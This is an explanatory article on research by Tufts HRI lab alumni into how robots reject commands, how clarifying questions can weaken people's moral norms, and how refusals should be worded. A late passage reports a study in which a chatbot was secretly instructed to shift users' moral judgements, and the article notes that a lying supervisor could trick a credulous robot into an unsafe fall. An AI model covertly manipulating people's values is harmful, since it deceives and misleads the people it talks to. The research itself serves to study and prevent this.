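# Tufts Human-Robot Interaction Lab alumni and their research on robot ethics

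## Who left the Tufts lab, and what research did they take with them?

The Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts University, near Boston, builds robots that people can talk to. Its director is Matthias Scheutz, a professor of computer and cognitive science who also holds a doctorate in philosophy. According to Tufts, the lab aims to develop robots that take instructions in ordinary language and justify their behaviour by appeal to norms and ethical principles. Part of this work concerns robots that refuse orders. Several people who trained in the lab have since continued this research, or similar work, at other institutions.

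The central idea is that a useful robot must sometimes refuse orders, because the people who give them make mistakes. Scheutz and Gordon Briggs, who had just finished a doctorate in the lab, made this case to general readers in *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, published in Scientific American. They describe two orders that a robot should refuse. In the first, a distracted owner thinks the robot has reached the dining table and tells it to pour the olive oil, but it is still in the kitchen and pours the oil onto a hot stove. In the second, an elderly woman dozes off on a park bench, and a prankster sends her care robot away to buy him a pizza.

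Robots should also be able to say "no" for a more ordinary reason, which is that people working together often discover through a "no" that they have misunderstood each other. Briggs, Williams and colleagues illustrate this in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* by rewriting an Isaac Asimov story. In their version, a robot sent to fetch selenium answers that it expects to fail because the charts show volcanic activity in that sector, and the engineer names other sectors. They add that hardly anyone minds a robot declining a job it cannot do, and that the unease is about robots that decline jobs they could do.

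A few terms recur throughout this research. A directive is an utterance meant to get the listener to do something, such as a command or request. A command rejection is a robot's spoken refusal of a directive, with or without a reason. A moral norm is a shared rule about what is permitted, required or forbidden in a given setting. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. For example, someone who answers the offer of another drink with "I have an early flight" is declining it. Face threat is how much an utterance conflicts with someone's wish for approval or for freedom to act. A blunt refusal can threaten the face of whoever gave the order, which is one reason researchers began to study the wording of refusals in its own right.

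### Five conditions for accepting a directive

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) start from Herbert Clark's account of conversation, in which a listener attends to the speaker, hears the words, works out their literal meaning and then works out what the speaker intends. They add a distinction between understanding a proposal and agreeing to it. A robot that hears "Could you deliver the package?" has to recognise that the question, which is grammatically about its abilities, is a request, and then decide whether to carry it out.

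For that decision they set five conditions, of the kind that linguists call felicity conditions:

1. Knowledge. The robot must know how to do the thing.
2. Capacity. It must be physically able to do it, both in general and at this moment.
3. Goal priority and timing. It must be free to do it now. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) has a good example: a nurse robot passes over one patient's request for water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest.
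4. Social role and obligation. The robot's role must oblige it to do this for this speaker. A robot that follows any stranger who says "please follow me" fails here, in an example from Briggs and colleagues.
5. Normative permissibility. Doing it must not violate a norm. The robot taxi in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that declines an illegal U-turn, even with nobody watching, is refusing on this ground.

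Other researchers had already built robots that could give excuses of the first few kinds, and a separate field, machine ethics, was working on the fifth. Briggs and Scheutz found no single system that covered the whole range and gave the matching explanation. They acknowledged that the conditions were not easy to check. Even knowledge, which looks like the simplest, is complicated if a robot can learn. Besides saying "I don't know how," the robot should consider whether it could learn the task, from whom, and whether it could do so before the person lost patience.

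Role and norm also overlap in practice. In another case from Briggs and colleagues, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot leaves the house and tears a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor had the right to ask for a plank, but the robot was wrong about property and about how much a short request permits.

### The robot at the table edge

Briggs and Scheutz tested their conditions on a Nao, a humanoid robot 23 inches tall with cameras and sonar. It ran DIARC, the software architecture that Scheutz's group had been developing since at least 2006. DIARC divides the work among connected components. One turns speech into a formal statement of what the speaker wants. Another stores the robot's beliefs and draws inferences from them, including about obligations and permissions. A goal manager selects and runs action scripts, and a dialogue component queries the others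 and composes the reply.

The rule for taking on a goal is short:

$$obl(\alpha, \varphi) \land \lnot per(\alpha, \lnot\varphi) \Rightarrow goal(\alpha, \varphi)$$

An agent adopts a goal if it has an obligation to achieve it and no permission to leave it undone. Obligations come from roles. A supervisor's wishes create an obligation unless the goal belongs to a reserved class, for which only an administrator's wishes count. In this demonstration, permission to refuse comes from a single safety principle, under which every agent may decline an action that might harm any agent, including the robot. Under another rule, walking forward one metre may harm the robot if there is no support ahead, unless the robot has a recorded exception.

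The person has the robot sit down and stand up, then tells it to walk forward, which would take it off the edge of the table. The robot has no belief about the edge yet. Because the speaker is a superior and no safety rule applies, the system adopts the goal. It switches on the sonar only when the walking script starts, and the sonar detects no surface ahead. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and records the reason, which the dialogue component turns into speech: "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

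The person repeats the order in the same words at the same table, but the robot's beliefs now include the missing support. Under the harm rule, the action counts as unsafe and the robot may decline. In its first refusal, the robot reported a failed action. This time, its belief about harm keeps the system from adopting the goal at all, and the robot answers, "But, it is unsafe."

Then the person says "I will catch you." The robot says "Okay", and on the next order it walks off the table. The promise evidently counts as the exception that the harm rule allows. Briggs and Scheutz do not explain how the sentence becomes an exception, or why the sonar check that stopped the first attempt does not stop the last one.

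The robot takes the promise on trust. None of the published rules requires it to check whether the person is close enough to catch it or intends to. In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz call the robot "credulous" and acknowledge that a malicious person could have tricked it into a bad fall. The role rules offer some protection against strangers, whose wishes create no obligation, but none against a supervisor who lies. The safety principle is also crude because it doesn't account for the size of the harm or the urgency of the job. Any possible harm to anyone blocks the goal until someone removes the block with one reassuring sentence.

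Two related demonstrations used an obstacle instead of the edge. Ackerman describes both in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*. In one, the person tells the robot to walk into a wall that the person knows is not solid. In the other, the robot refuses because the speaker lacks the right social relationship to it. Briggs and Scheutz presented all of these demonstrations as proofs of concept. They had hand-coded the function that looks up why a goal was unacceptable, and they wanted to replace it with something more general.

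They also planned two kinds of evaluation: in-person trials, and written scenarios for raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Online rating, usually of videos, became the common method in the research that followed. Researchers film a short exchange between a person and a robot, vary one element, such as the wording of a refusal, and ask online participants to judge it. They often report the result as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival. For example, a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of a difference means that the ratings are ten times more probable if two wordings differ in how harsh they seem than if they don't. A factor of one tenth is equally strong evidence for no difference. A Bayes factor is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, so someone who initially put the odds of a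 difference at one to a hundred should put them at one to ten after a Bayes factor of 10.

With random assignment, a study of this kind can show that the wording caused the difference in ratings. It provides much less evidence about what people do when they themselves have given the order to a robot in front of them, or about whether any effect lasts until the following week.

### Where the researchers went

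Briggs took the refusal work with him most directly. Scheutz and Ariel Goldberg supervised his 2016 dissertation, *Toward Dialogue and Reasoning Mechanisms*, which sets refusal within a broader account of conversation. It describes an architecture that can understand non-literal requests and make them when the social context calls for it (Briggs, 2016). By December 2016 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory. That month he told Mirsky (2016), in the interview *Getting Robots to Say No*, that much of his research interest lay in conversational pragmatics, the study of how people infer intentions from speech when the same words can mean different things.

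His later papers with Scheutz reflect that interest. In *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately to Indirect Speech Acts*, Briggs and Scheutz point out that most work on indirect requests had aimed at recognising them, with much less attention to how a reply should differ from a reply to a plain order. Briggs stayed at the Naval Research Laboratory's Navy Center for Applied Research in Artificial Intelligence, where some of his later research concerns causation.

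Tom Williams left with a different specialism, language. He earned a joint doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Tufts in 2017, with Scheutz chairing his committee. His dissertation, *Situated Natural Language Interaction in Uncertain and Open Worlds*, was about how a robot can hold a conversation when it does not know everything about its surroundings. Kirshner records in *Tom Williams honored with CRA Undergraduate Research Faculty Mentoring Award* that Williams joined the Colorado School of Mines that autumn. He is now an associate professor there and directs the Mines Interactive Robotics Research Lab (MIRRORLab).

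Tom Williams, of Colorado School of Mines, kept working with DIARC, the Tufts lab's software, after he left. His publication list includes a 2019 overview of DIARC, written with Scheutz and other members of the Tufts group. The list also includes a 2015 paper by Williams, Briggs and Scheutz, among others, on getting robots beyond literal commands, so Williams and Briggs were already working together as students. Robot ethics becomes prominent in the list only from 2019 onwards, after his move to Mines, with papers on whether talking robots might weaken human moral norms and on how people perceive a robot that does not comply.

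Jason R. Wilson's research concerns how an assistive robot should treat the person it helps. Wilson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a joint Tufts doctorate in 2017, under Scheutz and Linda Tickle-Degnen, for a dissertation on designing an assistive robot that preserves the dignity of older adults. One task he studied was sorting medication, where a robot that takes over may sort the pills correctly but leave the patient with less control. After three years as a postdoctoral fellow at Northwestern University, Wilson joined Franklin & Marshall College in Pennsylvania in 2020 as an assistant professor. In later papers he treats human autonomy as a design principle and looks for ways to measure it, and in spring 2025 he taught a course on machine ethics. His work shares with that of Briggs and Williams a concern with when a robot should refrain from acting, though refusal is not his main subject.

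Vasanth Sarathy, a former intellectual-property lawyer, completed a doctorate in 2020 under Scheutz and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He worked as a senior researcher at the company Smart Information Flow Technologies before returning to Tufts as a research assistant professor. Tufts describes his subject as social reasoning and building "socially-competent and safe AI", with methods that include large language models. Scheutz has also moved towards language models. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), he notes that companies are exploring them to generate a robot's sequences of actions, and the article argues for safeguards that reflect social norms.

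Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist and former postdoctoral researcher in human-robot interaction at Tufts, has the most visible position in AI safety of anyone in this group. She co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the institute's profile *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, she credits her husband, the physicist Max Tegmark, with drawing her into the study of intelligence and into activism, so it would be a stretch to attribute her role there to the lab.

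Williams has also trained researchers at Mines, including Ruchen Wen, who finished a doctorate there in 2023 and began a postdoc at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, that August. Wen's *Curriculum Vitae* lists several papers on role ethics, an approach that derives duties from a person's or robot's roles and relationships. It also lists a 2024 paper, written with two Maryland colleagues, on using GPT-4 as a moral reasoner for rejecting commands. That paper addresses the question studied at Tufts, but with a very different kind of software from DIARC.

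Terran Mott, another of Williams's doctoral graduates, studied which politeness strategies a robot should use when it does not comply. Mott's publication list, *Terran Mott*, also includes papers on search-and-rescue robots, the remote operation of robots in therapy, and how much autonomy space robots should have.

Ryan Blake Jackson worked with Williams on command rejection from the early years of the MIRRORLab. In 2021 Jackson was still there, and joined Briggs, Williams and Scheutz in writing the paper on why robots should say no. In Jackson's best-known experiments with Williams, the robot has only asked a person which of two things they meant, and has not yet refused anything.

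## Can a robot's clarifying question weaken a moral norm?

A robot that can see two cups and hears "bring me the cup" should probably ask which one, since fetching the wrong cup usually wastes more time than asking. A question about which of several possible meanings the speaker intended is called a clarification request. Williams had helped build the ability to ask such questions into DIARC, the Tufts lab's software, while Scheutz and Briggs had worked on the part that checks norms. At Mines, Jackson and Williams found a problem with the order in which those two parts ran.

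### A question asked too early

After DIARC identifies the kind of action a speaker wants, it tries to match each phrase to a particular thing in the world, a step called reference resolution. If every phrase has exactly one match, the order goes to the goal manager, which checks it against the robot's forbidden actions and states. If a phrase had two likely matches, the old system asked which one the speaker meant before checking any norms. Designers of such systems did this for efficiency, and it does no harm when the question is about which cup the speaker means.

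*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) gives an example of a clarifying question that weakens a moral norm. A person tells a robot to punch the student. The robot knows of two students, so it asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. The person picks Alice. The robot checks the command against its norms only after this answer, and then refuses to punch Alice. Its question made it seem willing to punch one of the students, and its refusal to punch Alice doesn't show whether it would have punched Bob.

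The philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation helps explain why the question gives this impression. Grice held that people normally assume their conversation partners are being cooperative, and he described cooperation in a series of maxims. The maxim of relation is that speakers should offer or request only what is relevant to the conversation's immediate needs. The maxim of quantity is that they should offer or request as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.

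Suppose the robot would never punch anyone. Then the answer "Alice" cannot affect what it does next, so its question breaks both maxims by being irrelevant and asking for information it cannot use. A listener who assumes that the robot is being cooperative will look for a reading on which the question makes sense, and the obvious one is that the robot is willing to punch at least one of the two. That willingness is a false implicature of the question.

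Jackson and Williams expected that people would misjudge the robot and might also come to see the act itself as more acceptable. The second effect is more surprising and harder to establish. They reasoned that norms depend partly on what other members of a community seem to accept, and that people treat talking robots somewhat like members.

### Ratings before and after the question

Williams's group first tested both ideas with written scenarios. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (2018), Williams, Jackson and Lockshin asked 47 people online to imagine a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of them, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling the robot to destroy the computer and hearing it ask whether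 they meant the left one or the right one, and rated the act again.

After the robot's question, participants' average rating of how permissible they found the act rose from 2.4 to 3.8, with a Bayes factor of 1069 in favour of an increase. They also became more likely to think that the robot would consider the act permissible (3.1 to 4.6, Bayes factor 1319) and that it would obey (4.1 to 5.2, Bayes factor 1099). Their average rating of the act's permissibility was still just below the midpoint of the scale, so as a group they still leaned towards calling the act wrong.

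This study had no control group, and people may change their answers just because someone asks them the same thing twice. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore ran a similar study with 60 people, about half of whom read about an order to inspect the computer rather than destroy it. Ratings rose more in the "destroy" group, with Bayes factors of 106.8 for participants' own view and 9397.6 for the view they attributed to the robot.

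In 2019 Jackson and Williams moved from text to video. For *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, they filmed Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, in a room with two computers. They recruited 60 Americans through Mechanical Turk and excluded two who could not identify the robot afterwards, leaving two groups of 29. Most participants had little experience with robots.

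All participants first read that robots should behave ethically and should not intentionally damage property. They then watched a fifteen-second clip in which a person asks whether Dan's experiment is still running, and Pepper points to a computer and answers that it has been running there all night. The clip was meant to establish that the computers mattered. Participants then gave their first ratings, using the same seven-point scale to rate whether it would be permissible for the robot to knock over one of the computers and whether the robot would think it was permissible.

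Participants then watched a ten-second clip. In the control group's version, the person says "Please inspect the computer," and Pepper asks whether to inspect the one on the left or the one on the right. The other group's version replaced "inspect" with "knock over". Both groups then answered the two questions again. Because both groups heard a clarifying question and rated the same act twice, neither factor can explain a difference between them.

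At the start, participants clearly thought that knocking over a computer was wrong. The average rating of their own view was very probably between 1.8 and 2.6, and the average for the robot's presumed view between 2.4 and 3.4. After the second clip, both ratings had risen more in the "knock over" group, with a Bayes factor for the difference of 309.6 for participants' own view and 331.1 for the robot's presumed view.

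Each difference was about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread), which researchers conventionally call a large effect. With only 58 people, the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

Jackson and Williams also compared the video study with their earlier text study. People who watched someone else give the immoral order shifted about as much as people who had imagined giving it themselves. The Bayes factor was 0.3, which is modest evidence for no difference. Bystanders may therefore be as susceptible as the person talking to the robot, although nobody in either study had given a robot an order.

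### Was it the robot's question or the human's request?

The two groups in the video study heard different things from the human as well as from the robot. One group heard a person ask for an inspection, and the other heard a person politely ask a robot to knock over a computer. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request alone might have caused the shift. This is a serious objection because the person seems sensible and at home in the lab, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that this computer was scrap.

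Jackson and Williams mention two other possible explanations. The "knock over" group encountered the idea of knocking over a computer more often than the control group did, and repetition may have made it seem less shocking. It is also sometimes fine to knock over a computer, for instance if it is already broken. They respond to the second point by noting how low the first ratings were. That doesn't rule it out, because participants gave those ratings before they heard the request, which might have suggested that the computer was worthless.

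Jackson (2022) suggests a better test in the doctoral thesis *Agency and Influence*. Participants would give their first rating after the human's request but before the robot's question. This baseline would include any effect of the request, so any further rise would have to come from something later.

It is also unclear what a higher rating means. Someone might give one because they decided that the computer must be broken, while still objecting as strongly as ever to destroying valuable equipment. Jackson and Williams raised this problem themselves, asking whether participants concluded that damaging important equipment was acceptable, that the robot thought the computers unimportant, or that its maker had a good reason for letting it knock them over. They thought interviews with people who had met the robot in person would be the best way to find out.

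The 2020 paper describes the earlier studies as showing that robots can weaken "human moral norms". The journal version of *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022) changes this to the more cautious "human (application of) moral norms". The change is justified because the studies showed a shift in people's judgement of one act in one setting.

### Checking norms before asking

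Whatever caused the shift in ratings, the robot's question was still misleading, and that part could be fixed. Jackson and Williams did so by moving the norm check ahead of the question. Their algorithm starts when reference resolution returns more than one possible meaning, and it has three steps:

1. Simulate each meaning. The system makes a temporary copy of what the robot knows about itself and its surroundings, and looks for a series of actions that would carry out the order. It checks for forbidden actions and forbidden states, and for anything an action needs that is missing. If an action passes, the system assumes that it would succeed. The simulation covers causes and effects but not physics, so it cannot predict that the robot will fall over.
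2. Sort the meanings. Those that pass go on one list. Those that fail go on another, with the reason, such as a forbidden action or a skill that the robot lacks.
3. Respond. If no meaning passed, the robot explains what is wrong with each. If exactly one passed, the robot says that it assumes the person meant that one, and begins. If several passed, it asks which the person meant and mentions only those.

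They demonstrated the algorithm on a simulated robot with five objects in view: a mug, two notebooks (one red, one green) and two vases, of which one was plastic and the other fragile. The robot was forbidden to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase.

| Order | Meanings that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook | Both notebooks | Asks whether the person wants the green one or the red one |
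| Destroy the notebook | Neither | Explains that it cannot destroy either, because destroying is a forbidden action |
| Get the vase | The plastic vase only | Announces that it assumes the plastic vase, explains why it cannot get the fragile one, and starts fetching |
| Destroy the vase | Neither | Explains that it cannot destroy either |

The old system would have responded to "Destroy the notebook" by asking which notebook to destroy.

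"Get the vase" is the most debatable case. The words fit both vases equally well, and the robot chooses the plastic one only because it is not allowed to fetch the other. It may misjudge what the person wanted, but the guess cannot lead to a forbidden act because the robot has already checked that fetching the plastic vase is permitted. Jackson and Williams considered having the robot wait for confirmation but decided against it because it would slow down people with honest intentions. They accept that waiting may be better where a wrong guess would have serious consequences. The guess is less reliable when the robot cannot see everything, such as a third vase out of view, or when only one permitted meaning remains after the system has ruled out dozens of forbidden ones.

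The list of failures combines what the robot must not do with what it cannot do, and some orders involve both. Suppose someone wants a colleague's backpack to break into the laptop inside. A robot that refuses only because its arms are too weak implies that a stronger robot would comply. This is much the same kind of false implicature as before. For their 2025 paper *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues had 97 people choose between refusals of orders that were both wrong and difficult. In 258 of 291 choices, people preferred a refusal that gave the moral reason, with or without the practical one. The algorithm records both kinds of reasons but has no rule that puts the moral reason first.

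### The cash-box test

To evaluate the new method, Jackson and Williams showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, a person arrives at the office, learns from Pepper that nobody else is in yet, claims to deserve a bonus, and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green cash box or the red one, a question the old system actually produced despite a ban on stealing. In the other, Pepper gives the new system's reply that it cannot steal either box because stealing is a forbidden action.

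| What participants rated | Effect of the new reply | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent the robot seemed | Higher | 797.6 |
| How appropriate its reply was | Higher | 7691.4 |
| Whether it would be permissible for the robot to comply | Lower | 18.7 |
| Whether the robot would think it permissible to comply | Lower | 12924.4 |

Both groups heard the same immoral request from the same person, so the request cannot explain why their ratings differed. The robot's reply affected the ratings, which answers the main objection to the 2019 study.

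The largest Bayes factor is the least surprising. One robot had just called stealing forbidden and the other had asked which box to steal, so people judged the two robots' views of what was permissible differently. The evidence of a difference in people's own moral views is much weaker. Its Bayes factor of 18.7 is still respectable, and someone who started at even odds should end up about 95 per cent confident of a difference. But it comes from a one-tailed test, which considers only differences in the predicted direction and can as much as double the Bayes factor, whereas the 2019 tests were two-tailed.

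Participants also gave ratings only once, after the video. If those who heard "which box?" were more tolerant of stealing than those who heard the refusal, the question may have weakened the norm or the refusal may have strengthened it. Jackson and Williams recognise this and conclude that their method reinforced the norm "or at least avoided weakening" it.

The 2019 study measured people's views before and after, but it changed the human's request along with the robot's question. The 2020 test kept the request the same but had no baseline. Together they make it plausible that the question weakens the norm. But both studies' results would look the same if the immoral request had made people more tolerant, the question had added nothing, and a refusal had reversed that effect. A third group in the cash-box test, whose video ended right after the request, would have helped tell these explanations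 apart. The distinction matters less to a robot designer, because refusing works better than asking the question under either explanation.

Jackson and Williams note another limitation. The video of the old system stops at the question, but in real use the person would have chosen a box and the robot would then have refused to steal it. The 2019 clips stop at the same point, so both studies measured people's reactions before the robot could correct the false impression. Jackson and Williams did not test the full exchange, but they doubt that a later refusal would remove the whole difference, because refusing to steal one box does not rule out stealing the other. They also note that the robot refuses two turns sooner with the new reply.

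### From videos to working robots

The algorithm works best when an order has only a few possible meanings. "Take the thing to the place" might have hundreds in a cluttered building. Simulating them all could take too much computing power, and nobody would want to listen to a question listing them all. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot could say which words it did not understand. Or it could check two or three likely meanings, mention those that pass, and ask whether the person meant something else.

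The algorithm also deals only with uncertainty about which thing the speaker means. It doesn't handle uncertainty about whether "Can you punch Shaun?" is a request or a question about the robot's abilities, or speech recognition errors such as confusing "brake" with "break". The same method could handle these cases if the earlier parts of DIARC passed on several possible readings instead of only the best one.

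A more basic weakness is that someone has to write the prohibitions in advance. The person in the cash-box video says "steal", which is also the name of the forbidden action. A real thief would more likely say "bring me the cash box". A ban on "steal" would not stop that order unless someone had also forbidden fetching the box, just as fetching the fragile vase was forbidden in the demonstration. Jackson and Williams agree that robots need richer moral reasoning, with norms that depend on the setting and the robot's role.

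The evidence about people has gaps too. All of these studies measured ratings, and none gave participants a chance to damage or steal anything, or to stop someone else from doing so. It is also unknown how long the effect lasts. In the study by Williams and colleagues, sessions averaged 4.2 minutes and there was no follow-up.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were and then discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings on a nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later, the average was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change reliably. A short conversation can therefore shift a moral judgement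 for at least two weeks, but this chatbot was instructed to persuade people, whereas Pepper only asked one question.

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the clarification effect, and nobody appears to have tested it with a robot in the room. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025), from Williams's lab, published a replication with 200 online participants, but it concerns how robots should word their responses to unethical commands. Hanson and colleagues still cite the 2018 and 2019 studies as their evidence that robots can weaken norms.

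Jackson and Williams used videos instead of a live test because they did not think it was right to make participants order a robot to do something the participants believed was immoral. But in a live test, an actor could give the order while the participant watched, much as in the videos.

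## How should a robot phrase a refusal?

The wording of a refusal matters only if people take notice when a robot objects. Briggs and Scheutz tested this at Tufts before they published their five conditions for accepting a directive. They had people order a robot to destroy something it appeared to have just made.

### Do people heed a robot that objects?

*When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, describes an experiment in which participants believed they were trying out a speech interface. As each participant entered the room, a Nao robot put the last can on a red tower of aluminium cans and expressed pride in the result. A yellow tower and a blue one already stood nearby. The participant's task was then to get the robot to knock down at least one tower, and preferably more.

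The Nao robot knocked down the yellow and blue towers without complaint. When someone ordered it to knock down the red one, it answered, "But I just built the red tower." After a second order, it said, "Please, I worked really hard on it." After the third, it said, "Please, no," knelt and sobbed. After the fourth, it shuffled over to the tower and knocked it down.

In the first of these experiments, about half of the people whose robot protested left the red tower standing. In a comparison group whose robot did not protest, nobody left it standing. Later versions produced similar results when a different robot had built the tower, and when the Nao was replaced with a Create, a wheeled robot related to the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

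All of those robots spoke, so people might have been responding to a human-like voice more than to the objection itself. Briggs and colleagues therefore compared speech with text on a laptop screen. They recruited 53 Tufts students but discarded the data from 11 because of technical faults. Eight of the 21 students who heard the protest spared the red tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read it. That difference could easily be chance. They concluded from a further analysis that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, which is odd because more students spared the tower after reading the protest. It is safer to conclude that a robot can get people to reconsider without a voice.

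Of 29 people who switched to another tower after an objection, 13 later went back to the red one and had the robot knock it down.

These experiments have an advantage over the later video studies because participants gave the orders themselves, to a robot in front of them. But an experimenter outside the room listened in and controlled the robot remotely, so it made no decisions and used no moral reasoning. It also pleaded to save something it had built, which is very different from refusing to help with a theft, and it gave in at the fourth order.

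The results also don't show which part of the protest worked, because the robot always combined a reason with a display of distress. In the speech group, four of the six people who explained why they had spared a tower mentioned the robot's emotional display. In the text group, ten of eleven mentioned its reluctance. A robot that gave its reason calmly might have less influence than one that sobbed.

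### Matching the refusal to the request

The Tufts research on refusals had concentrated on whether a robot should refuse, and at Mines, Jackson, Wen and Williams studied how it should phrase a refusal. They focused on face threat, the potential to damage someone's public self-image. In a moral refusal, this threat comes mainly from the disapproval the refusal expresses. Only the person's self-image matters, because the robot has none to protect.

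They hypothesized that the face threat of a refusal should be proportional to the severity of the norm violation in the request. A robot that scolds someone over something minor breaks the norm of politeness and may lose people's trust and esteem. One that responds too gently to a seriously wrong request may seem to approve of it, even while refusing.

Jackson, Wen and Williams tested this in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019) by showing 58 people videos of Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship, a game in which each player hides ships from the other. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money.

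Pepper replies with either a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant watched all four combinations, in varying orders, and rated each one on scales from 0 to 100. On the harshness scale, 50 meant "about right".

| Request | Reply | Harshness (Bayes factor) | Robot's likeability |
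|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right (1.4) | No clear change |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh (88,850) | Fell (Bayes factor 96.4) |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough (2.7) | No clear change |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right (3.0) | No clear change |

All four harshness ratings were in the direction the hypothesis predicted. The evidence that people thought the rebuke too harsh for the hint is overwhelming, but the evidence that they thought the question too soft for the wallet is weak. Participants liked Pepper less only when it overreacted, so Jackson and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of a milder refusal.

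Two requests and two replies are also too few to show that a refusal should be "proportional". The same harshness ratings would fit a cruder rule of rebuking only serious offences. The evidence that people like a robot more when its reply fits the request is weaker still. If they did, a rebuke should make the robot less likeable after the hint request than after the wallet request. A statistical model that included this effect did slightly worse than one that left it out, though the gap was too small to be conclusive.

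The main argument against mild refusals was that they might signal approval, but the experiment found no sign of that. Participants' ratings of whether Pepper could permissibly comply depended on the request, not the reply. This differs from the studies in which a clarifying question seemed to make people more tolerant of a wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest the reason is that the clarifying question implied a willingness to comply, while neither of Pepper's replies did.

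That explanation is plausible, but this experiment could not test it because it had no third reply that did imply willingness. The later cash-box test included such a reply, and permissibility ratings did differ in that test.

### Should a robot cater to gender bias?

Pepper has a feminine voice, a narrow waist and a skirt-like base. Politeness norms differ for men and women, so people might have judged a more masculine robot's rebuke differently. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, repeated the Battleship experiment with a Nao, whose shape they considered less gendered. Half of the 118 participants interacted with "Bob", which had a male voice and blue subtitles, and half with "Alice", which had a female voice and pink subtitles. The student who made the request was a man for some participants and a woman for others.

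People again found the rebuke too harsh for the hint and the question too soft for the wallet. This time the evidence for the second judgement was strong, and it is the best support so far for the idea that a robot can be too gentle. If people had found the question about right, ratings this far from the ideal would turn up in fewer than one in a thousand such studies.

The results for gender are much harder to interpret. Men seemed to like Bob more after he issued a rebuke and Alice less after she did. Women seemed to prefer a robot of the same gender as the student it was refusing. Participants also judged the robot too polite when it refused a man, which suggests it should have been sharper with him. Jackson and colleagues had expected people to object more to a robot refusing a man. To explain the opposite result, they cite research showing that people more readily hold men responsible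 for wrongdoing and see women as deserving protection.

The evidence for many of these patterns is weak. The genders of participant, student and robot make eight combinations, with about fifteen people in each. The likeability ratings depended on all five factors at once, so the researchers had to keep dividing the data to interpret them. Once they corrected for the number of comparisons, neither the contrast between Bob and Alice nor the women's preference for matching genders showed a significant difference between any two groups.

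A designer who simply followed the ratings would give a refusing robot a male voice and have it speak more sharply to men. There is a practical argument for doing so. Jackson, Wen and Williams had warned that a robot that loses people's trust and esteem by refusing becomes a less effective teammate. Earlier research that Jackson and colleagues review also suggests that people generally prefer robots whose apparent gender fits the stereotype for the job, such as male security robots and female healthcare robots.

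Others want designers to push against such preferences. In ISPR's *Can feminist robots challenge our biases?* (2022), a first-person essay, a researcher hopes that a feminist approach can help close the field's gender divide and make robots more engaging. On that view, designers can challenge a stereotype and still build a robot that people like.

*Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (2022), by Katie Winkle, Jackson, Williams and others, offers some support. They compared reactions in the United States, Sweden and Japan to a female-presenting robot's replies to sexist abuse, and found that a robot could gain credibility by breaking the gender norms people might expect it to follow.

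Some roboticists would go further and stop building humanoid robots altogether. A Georgia Tech account of Ayanna Howard's research on robot gender mentions this position. Howard does not go that far, and thinks social robots could do good, for instance as company in elder care. Jackson and colleagues doubt that a neutral voice would be enough to stop people from gendering a robot, since its name, shape, job and manner of speaking also give cues. They call it "open for debate" whether designers should try to prevent gendering.

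The case for catering to the bias looks weak at present, because its benefits rest on small and unstable differences in ratings. If robots influence norms, as Jackson and Williams believe, a robot that scolds men but not women could also reinforce the stereotype behind those ratings.

### Blame and the choice of words

Before telling someone off, people weigh how severe the offence is, whether the other person knew that the request was wrong, who else is listening, and whether they themselves are in a position to criticise. In *Why and How Robots Should Say "No"*, Briggs and colleagues propose to bring these considerations together under the idea of blame.

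They borrow a model from the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. In this model, people blame someone for a norm violation only if that person caused it. If the act was intentional, the amount of blame depends on how good the person's reasons were. If it was unintentional, people assign blame only when the person could have prevented it and had a duty to. Briggs and colleagues want a robot to apply this kind of reasoning at four levels:

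1. How much blame would the robot deserve if it complied?
2. How much blame does the person deserve for asking?
3. How much of that blame should the robot express? The person may deserve a sharp rebuke that a robot of low standing is in no position to give.
4. How much blame will the robot attract for refusing, and for any embarrassment or other harm that its criticism causes the person?

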